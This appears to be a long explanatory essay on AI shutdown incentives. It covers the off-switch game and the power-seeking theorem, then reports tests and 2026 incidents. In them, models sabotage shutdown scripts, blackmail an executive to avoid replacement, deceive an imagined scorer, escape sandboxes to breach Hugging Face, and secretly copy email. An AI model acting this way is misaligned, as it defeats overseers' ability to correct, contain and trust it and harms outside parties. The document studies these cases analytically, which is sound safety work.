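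Suppose the robot believes that *u* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and if it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it asks, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by asking and leaving the switch alone, even though nobody gave it a rule about switches.

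This works because the human's decision carries information about *u*, unlike a shutdown caused by lightning. If the human tossed a coin, asking would be worth half of −2, or −1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off.

The result therefore depends on the human being a reasonably good judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler a big red off switch. Suppose the robot is more confident, with a probability of 0.9 that its action is worth 10 and 0.1 that it is worth −20, and the human makes the wrong decision 30% of the time. Asking is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so by its own calculation the robot does better to bypass the human. The table shows the average results for both sets of beliefs, with and without human error.

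| Robot's belief that the action is good | How often the human errs | Act at once | Switch off | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | never | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 30% of the time | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | never | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 90% | 30% of the time | 7 | 0 | 5.7 |

A robot that is less sure of itself has reason to put up with a worse supervisor. At 60% confidence, asking remains the best choice until the human errs about 43% of the time. At 90%, it stops being the best choice at about 18%. These examples use a fixed error rate for simplicity. In the paper's own model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and the robot's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait is then

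σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where E[π′] measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and a responsive human both favour waiting. Confidence and a human who often overrules the robot favour going ahead.

The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. If it puts the probability that an action is good at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6, it will act without asking a human who errs 30% of the time. The average result is then −2, compared with 1.8 if it had asked. The robot is trying to help but has overrated its own judgement. Designers can't fix this by making it doubt everything, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra doubt reduces the robot's performance more as the number of possible actions grows.

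*The Off-Switch Game* also acknowledges that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of belief and human error, and criticised the original's mathematical assumptions as typically unrealistic. Neither paper explains how to build a machine that aims at what people want. If its makers get that wrong, the machine may ask the human about the wrong things.

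### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The case for instrumental goals had rested mostly on examples such as chess robots and paperclips, and a sceptic could say its supporters had picked convenient ones. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove a more general result. They studied simple mathematical worlds with a finite number of situations, or states. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

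Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or walk down a corridor to any of three rooms and stay there for good. Shutdown and the three rooms carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and only the long-run average counts, so the agent does best by going wherever the 4 is. In 18 of the 24 possible orders, the 4 is in one of the rooms. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown three times out of four, although nobody has rewarded the agent for staying on. This happens because three of the four possible outcomes require the agent to stay on. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown 99 times out of 100.

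Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Any reward function can be shuffled by reassigning its rewards among the states. If the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow another, then, under certain conditions on the layout of the world, at least as many of the shuffled functions favour the first choice as favour the second. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour the first choice, and an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will tend to avoid shutdown.

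*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it by the average reward an agent could obtain across many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two can expect 2/3. Money gives a person power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away. For a small example from that paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later showed that seeking power is optimal for at least three-quarters of the ways to shuffle rewards among states, up from at least half in the original result.

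The proof covers agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can observe completely, and it gives every shuffle equal weight. Turner and colleagues pointed out that most real tasks are not both finite and fully observable, and that even systems with superhuman skill rarely act optimally. They still expected the main conclusions to hold. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory to behaviour that systems learn in practice. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues also conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they did not yet have a formal account of when seeking power takes power away from anyone else.

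### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he denies that the arguments so far show that AI systems are likely to seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. An agent with several goals does not sacrifice all the others to the one that needs money. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

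A defender can reply that Thorstad's restraint comes from his other values, which a badly stated objective may leave out and intelligence would not supply. But as Thorstad points out, a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and nobody would need to fear it. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that the omissions will be large and will outweigh everything else the system has learned to value, and the tomato and key examples do not show this.

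He also objects that the power-seeking theorem is about avoiding shutdown, not taking over. It might help explain why a system that was already trying to take over would be hard to stop, but a machine with the goal of helping people or saving the whales would also achieve more by staying on. He seems right about the theorem. However, a machine that resists correction can do harm even if it is not trying to rule anyone, because its makers could not repair a mistake in its objective.

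One of Thorstad's objections adds Dreamland to the agent's world, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Under the theorem, most reward functions now favour Dreamland over the ordinary rooms because it has so many states. If agents really would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting states doesn't reliably predict what agents will do, and the argument that agents would resist shutdown loses its support too.

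The best reply is probably to stop counting possible goals. A robot built to fetch coffee has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid shutdown, because it can't fetch coffee in either. The argument still works for particular goals, but the theorem was supposed to show that the conclusion holds for most goals, and Dreamland casts doubt on that. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the rewards it has, regardless of what an agent with shuffled rewards would do. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice. Counting possible goals makes most sense when nobody knows anything about which goal a system has, but developers usually know something.

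The philosopher Dmitri Gallow's formal work also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But he objects, in Thorstad's summary, that disempowering humanity could close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This counts more against the fear of extinction than against the fear of losing control, because a machine could keep people alive and prosperous, and go on trading and talking with them, without leaving them able to switch it off.

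Gallow also argues that a machine can tend to keep its options open without tending to make them as secure as possible, and this is harder to answer. Suppose people have a 1% chance of switching the machine off. Its options are still open, so the tendency gives it no reason to remove that last 1%. It would need a goal that made even so small a risk worth removing, like the goal of Bostrom's agent that keeps counting its paperclips.

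### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for years, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the fear of AI turning on its makers confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. They said evolution gave humans this drive, but AI systems did not evolve. Turner and colleagues cite their article as an example of the view that people fear power-seeking machines because they imagine machines as human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report a related view, that an AI system has no reason to resist a shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself, and cite a 2015 interview with Facebook's AI expert.

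LeCun's opponents mostly agree with him about the human instincts. Bostrom begins his paper by warning against the same mistake. He borrows an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about old magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The illustrators wrongly assumed that a giant insect would find a human woman attractive. Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not care at all about status, rivals or its own life.

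The disagreement is about whether a machine would need instincts to preserve itself. In a 2016 article in Scientific American, Russell argued that self-preservation follows from having a purpose, because a machine cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead. The tendency is therefore neither innate nor put there by people. A robot whose "sole directive" was to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch. LeCun's point about evolution does not refute this, because the argument does not depend on evolved drives. Processes other than evolution could also produce such behaviour. If developers reward a system for finishing tasks, they may also be rewarding whatever helps it finish them, which could include getting round an interruption.

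But part of LeCun's view is stronger, because designers do not have to give a robot a single directive. They can add other aims, such as obeying an order to stop, and Omohundro allowed for this when he wrote "unless explicitly counteracted". The question is then how difficult the counteracting is. The off-switch game suggests that it is possible for an idealised robot with a competent supervisor, but does not settle whether developers can do it reliably in systems they train and only partly understand.

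### How well the argument fits language models

The first step fits language models fairly well. Human raters in post-training can approve of an answer because it flatters them or sounds confident. The reward is then an imitation, in Wiener's sense, of what developers want. Language models differ from Wiener's machines because nobody writes a purpose into them. Training changes their behaviour, and developers have to infer from that behaviour what the models have learned to aim at, if anything.

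Current models generally do not treat instructions as a literal-minded genie would. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why. The test shows that the model understood what a person would mean by the request. It is much weaker evidence of what an AI agent would do with real tools and a long task, because a model can describe a value correctly and still fail to act on it.

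Bostrom also assumes that the AI has a goal that reaches into the future. A chatbot whose task ends when it answers a question has little to gain from staying on. An AI agent that works for hours or days is closer to what he had in mind, because it cannot finish if someone stops it halfway. Even then, its goal normally ends with the task, and it may weigh that goal against other things it learned in training, including that it should stop when people tell it to. Thorstad notes that many versions of the argument assume AI systems choose actions to maximise some fixed quantity, and that this may not describe them well.

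The power-seeking theorem assumes an agent that acts optimally, sees all of its surroundings and has aims drawn at random. These assumptions fit language models less well. The models do not act optimally, and one browsing the web sees only a small part of its surroundings. Their aims, if they have any, are not random, because the models learn from human writing and developers then select for helpful behaviour. A model that cares only about paperclips is therefore unlikely, but a model could still care slightly too much about finishing its task.

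The off-switch game describes what developers would like to have more than what they have built. As far as anyone knows, a language model does not calculate how much an action is worth to its user and then choose between acting and asking. Developers can train it to ask before a risky step, or they can build the question into the software around it, as OpenAI does when its dots need the user to confirm a payment. The second method works even if the model has no reason of its own to ask. Both methods depend on a person reading the requests, but someone who gets dozens a day will probably approve a few without reading them, and an agent can take many steps in the time a person takes to read one request.

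An agent that can edit files, run commands and use passwords may be able to change the program meant to stop it.

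## Tests and incidents in which AI systems acted against their makers' wishes

In 2025, Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, gave language models the opportunity to act against their makers' wishes. That year, Anthropic also tested whether models would blackmail a person who planned to replace them. Both groups used invented situations in which nobody could get hurt. In July 2026, however, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of a real company.

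### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Palisade's researchers gave each model control of a computer and asked it to solve a short series of maths problems, fetching them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) counts a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models resisted by changing the script.

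In the first tests, published in May 2025, the researchers asked each model to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented it in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, while the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied. When the researchers left out the request, o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, but not which mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting when told that the shutdown came first, even if it left the problems unfinished. A model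 trying to survive would have had as much reason to resist the clearer order.

Palisade's much larger follow-up study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Some models still interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to, so ambiguity can't explain every case. But the results varied greatly between models and depended on the wording. Models disobeyed more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This difference is hard to explain if the models were protecting their own existence.

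According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper also distinguishes three claims that people tend to confuse. The first, which the tests support, is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that some future systems will do so unless developers intervene substantially. The third is that they will do so even when the result is an existential catastrophe. We can infer little about the third claim from a model resisting shutdown to finish maths problems.

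### The blackmail test

Anthropic's test put more pressure on the model. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, Summit Bridge, where a language model called Alex handles email. Alex's assigned goal is to promote American industrial competitiveness. From the company's messages, it learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, intends to replace it that afternoon with a model that has a different goal, and that he is having an affair. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless Johnson cancelled the replacement.

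The researchers tested 16 models from several developers, running each 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 12%. The widely repeated figure of "up to 96%" describes only the two highest-scoring models in one version of the test, where the model faced both replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's new direction. Anthropic reported blackmail in 84% of runs in an earlier test of Claude Opus 4, where the replacement shared its values. These figures are not estimates of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

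The researchers acknowledged that the situation was contrived. They had left the model few other ways to prevent the replacement, and they had put the affair and the deadline close together in a small set of emails. A model trained on many stories about cornered machines might simply have continued the story. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that tests can understate bad behaviour if models recognise them, though the runs in which the model noticed the test may have differed in other ways.

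Still, the models chose blackmail deliberately. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was unethical, then went ahead because it would serve the goal. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted this pattern, in which a system tries to stay in operation because doing so is useful for some other purpose. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

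### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that would prove it had succeeded. The instructions made clear that other methods would not count, and nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from everything else, and switched off some safeguards to find out the most the models could do.

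Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI reported in August that no model had ever solved 198 of them. OpenAI nevertheless launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to work for days. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that others were using the same internal store of software. It realised it could leave messages there and asked for ideas. The agents that found its message were supposed to be working alone, and one of them wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

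METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, a similar group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

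The agents looked for ways to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, alter the records of their own actions and tamper with the scoring. One agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. The agents became interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier tests that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and shared them. The next day, agents used the credentials and flaws in the platform's software to get into its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack.

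METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

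Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, still not knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, other agents at OpenAI were breaking into the company's research computers. On 19 July, some of them gained administrator control of part of that infrastructure. This set off an alert that led OpenAI to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

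Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier signs and failed to act on others. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, agents overloaded the software store and put it out of action. OpenAI closed the hole they had used and restarted its cyber tests three days later.

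### What the agents were trying to do

The best evidence about motive is the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. It is unusually explicit, though it does not fully record what caused their behaviour. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

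OpenAI describes the agents' aim differently, writing in its report that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The two accounts overlap, since the record of an earlier attempt might contain both an answer and clues about how OpenAI would mark it. METR's account of the main motive is more convincing, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no proper solution.

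The agents often recognised that they had no permission. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset because that would mean manipulating a real person, but it did not object to manipulating computers. In its search, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting people to what was happening, and none that tried.

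Most of the agents' deception was aimed at a scorer they imagined. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked actions, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. Agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people, but some gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. METR could not rule out worse cases. Its team had six days to review more than a thousand very long records, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. The team did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully.

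OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. This supports the worry that rewarding a system for finishing tasks also rewards whatever helps it finish. Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

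Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help other agents. One coordinator approved a test on condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath". A model protecting itself would not do this. Nor would one that cared only about its own score, although many volunteers had little budget left or believed they had already failed. A researcher pointed out to METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate in some settings, which could explain why they followed one another's instructions.

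### Other cases in 2026

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached outsiders. On 30 July, the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute had found agents running on both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online. The article also describes considerable deception. Tests run by independent bodies evidently need secure boundaries too.

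OpenAI began to publish incidents under a new disclosure framework in September. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, covered the first six, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". It is hard to judge how dangerous this was without knowing what the agent could do afterwards. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. This total cannot be compared with a count of confirmed break-ins.

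At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem before release and held the model back, an outcome that is more likely than it seems when such incidents are read as AI escaping its makers' control.

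In an October experiment, Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents to obtain the official answers to maths problems that did not exist and told them repeatedly never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on a BleepingComputer report, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the maths test. They looked for administrators' passwords, and some posed as members of staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

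Nobody had told those agents to break in, but they had an impossible task, an order never to stop and access to the internet. The resulting behaviour resembled July's attack on Hugging Face, even though the model reportedly came from a different developer. This makes it less plausible that the July attack was merely a quirk of one unreleased model.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the events of July, claiming that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate and had admitted internally to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that the state also accused OpenAI of ignoring earlier escapes, and that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences. OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented. It says it has added safeguards and published its findings, and it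 objects to being singled out for risks the whole industry faces. No court had tested the state's claims when the suit was filed.

Two days later, OpenAI disclosed a case that is harder to explain as an attempt to finish an assigned task. After its context (the material it was working from) was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them and did no harm. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour may have come from a safety measure, namely training models to resist prompt injections (instructions that outsiders hide in material an agent reads).

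People can also wrongly suspect rogue AI agents. When computer failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* found no evidence of this. Investigators and the companies pointed to ordinary causes such as a router installation and a software bug.

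### Escape or a badly secured task?

Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were happening and gave OpenAI's July incidents as his example. The Hindustan Times also reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that standard, OpenAI lost control for a time, because it could not constrain agents whose activities it had not noticed, and the agents got around barriers meant to contain them.

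People at the two companies have given a more ordinary explanation. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. OpenAI calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks and says the models were operating under reduced safeguards. On this reading, developers rewarded skilled systems for passing tests, gave them some tests they could not pass and did not contain the systems properly.

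Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* makes clear that he was talking about OpenAI, so his remark does not settle what the agents were trying to do.

| Evidence | If machines were escaping control | If people had badly secured a task | What happened in July |
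|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Agents have aims that outlast the task, such as avoiding shutdown or keeping people out | Agents mainly want to pass the test | Most wanted to understand or deceive the scorer, though some helped others at their own expense |
| Persistence | They continue after people withdraw the task or order them to stop | They stop when the task ends, or behave better with clear limits and a task they can do | They worked around barriers for days, but METR found some simply waiting after Hugging Face cut them off |
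| Harm | People cannot contain or repair the damage | Damage depends on what weak security exposed, and people can contain it | Agents breached real systems, but people revoked access, shut agents down and rebuilt equipment |

The second reading better fits what happened in July. OpenAI retested its models with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and found that their tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. An agent determined to escape should be harder to deter. But the result is preliminary and comes from the company with the most to gain from it. It also doesn't show what would happen if the agents could remove the safeguards themselves.

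This reading is harder to apply to the events of 19 July, when agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store and used them to regain administrator access. The intrusion could continue without any agent surviving or making a long-term plan, because the next group could pick up where the last had stopped. Anyone checking whether such an incident is over therefore has to look for what the agents left behind as well as for agents still running.

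The evidence for the first reading would be stronger if agents hid from their operators during ordinary work, copied themselves to keep running after a shutdown, or resisted an order they clearly understood. The shutdown tests showed hints of such resistance, though with almost nothing at stake. METR did not investigate whether the July agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

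The second reading is not very reassuring, because the argument for loss of control does not depend on malice. It requires only an incomplete objective and a system skilled at achieving it, and OpenAI's test had both. The July incident did not show the later step in that argument, in which agents try to prevent people from correcting them in general. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence for anything on that scale.

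### Developers mark their own work

Anthropic rates the risk from Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026, as "low". OpenAI describes July's attack as an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Either judgement may be right, but both companies are assessing products they need to sell, using tests they largely chose and information that outsiders mostly cannot see. A low rating also depends partly on how much the developer trusts its own safeguards, and OpenAI trusted its sandboxes until July. Such a rating is not a measured probability that something will go wrong.

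METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious, including the motives behind them and how training produced those motives. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR's work on Hugging Face shows how useful outside investigators can be, since OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted records and invited it back twice when it needed more data.

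But OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could examine, agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced its editing, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigators could not run their own tests on the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

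## Whether AI systems learn misconduct from stories about AI

Some researchers suspect that language models misbehave partly because their training data includes so much writing about AI misbehaving, from stories about HAL and Skynet to arguments about whether AI will escape human control. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a 2025 essay. If these researchers are right, writing about the fear that machines will turn on their makers could make that outcome more likely.

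### How a story could turn into an action

To continue a text well, a model has to learn how different kinds of character behave. It learns that ghosts walk through walls and that detectives notice the mud on a visitor's shoes. It also learns what characters called "AI" tend to do. Some answer questions politely, but many of the memorable ones lie to people or refuse to be switched off.

Post-training teaches the model to play one particular AI, a helpful assistant with a name such as Claude, but developers cannot cover every situation. If post-training contained nothing like the blackmail test, the model relies mainly on its pretraining. In that text, a machine that learns an executive's secret just before he shuts it down is often a character in a thriller, where it would probably use the secret.

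A model that behaved this way would not need to want to survive, because it would only be completing a familiar plot. It could still do harm if it had tools, because writing the command to send a threatening email would actually send it.

The explanation is compatible with the argument about instrumental goals. The models that reasoned that blackmail would serve their goal might have worked this out themselves or might have been imitating characters who reason like that, and the written reasoning could look the same either way.

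### Four models with different reading

One direct test is to train models that differ only in the text about AI they learn from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than commercial models have. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on similar text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The third was trained on ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the fourth on ordinary text plus invented documents in which they behaved well.

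The invented documents made up about 1% of the text used to train those two models. They were written as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. In the documents about good conduct, the AI often considered doing something harmful and then decided against it.

To measure conduct, the researchers described a situation, offered two actions and counted how often the model picked the bad one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. Each model answered all 4,174 questions in eight formats, because small models are easily swayed by wording and by which answer comes first. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote the invented documents about the same situations. They based the rest on a textbook and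 wrote no documents about those situations, to test whether what the models had learned carried over to new ones.

| What the model read | Bad choices before post-training, article questions | Bad choices before post-training, textbook questions | Bad choices after post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
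| Ordinary text plus bad conduct | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus good conduct | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Examples of good conduct had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. Examples of bad conduct raised the score by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. Choosing answers at random would score 50%, so the models trained on ordinary text and on examples of bad conduct were not far from guessing. The 45% score is therefore poor evidence that ordinary web text gives a model a strong tendency towards misconduct.

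The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text does some harm, since it made fewer bad choices than the model trained on unfiltered text. But the filter removed far more than stories about evil machines. It discarded any document containing a term such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "HAL 9000", so the comparison cannot show which texts made the difference.

The timing of the examples mattered a good deal. When Tice and colleagues added the examples of bad conduct only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, the model made bad choices in 74% of the article questions and 68% of the textbook questions. This is the study's clearest sign that training on accounts of misconduct can push a model towards it.

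The last column of the table shows the scores after post-training, when the researchers also told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The benefit of the good examples survived both post-training and further training on harmless tasks such as programming. Surprisingly, the model that had read about bad conduct throughout pretraining ended up better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. However, when they added the bad examples late, the model still made bad choices 43% of the time after post-training.

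The study has other limits. It tested whether models chose the better of two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. These models were too weak to attempt such tasks. The researchers trained each version only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance. They also tested OLMo-2 7B, a model of similar size that had not been trained on their documents. After post-training, and when given the same instruction, it made bad choices only 7.7% of the time. OLMo-2 7B was generally more capable, but its score suggests that developers can get a similar result without training on such documents.

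Training on examples of well-behaved AI also gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly much more widely. Tice and colleagues trained all four models further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and all four began to give harmful answers on other subjects. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when the researchers asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

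### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Anthropic's researchers came at the question from the other end. They had a capable model that had blackmailed someone in a test, and they wanted to know why. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude behave well had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour.
2. Training for other purposes, such as greater ability, had spilled over into misconduct.
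3. The safety training had gaps, and in those gaps Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models used conversations in which the model had no tools, but the blackmail test put it in charge of an email account. In such a test, they write, Claude treats its instructions as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and does what it expects an AI to do.

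Some of the evidence comes from a simulated test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped the Claude character but not the model's picture of other AIs. However, the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the misconduct.

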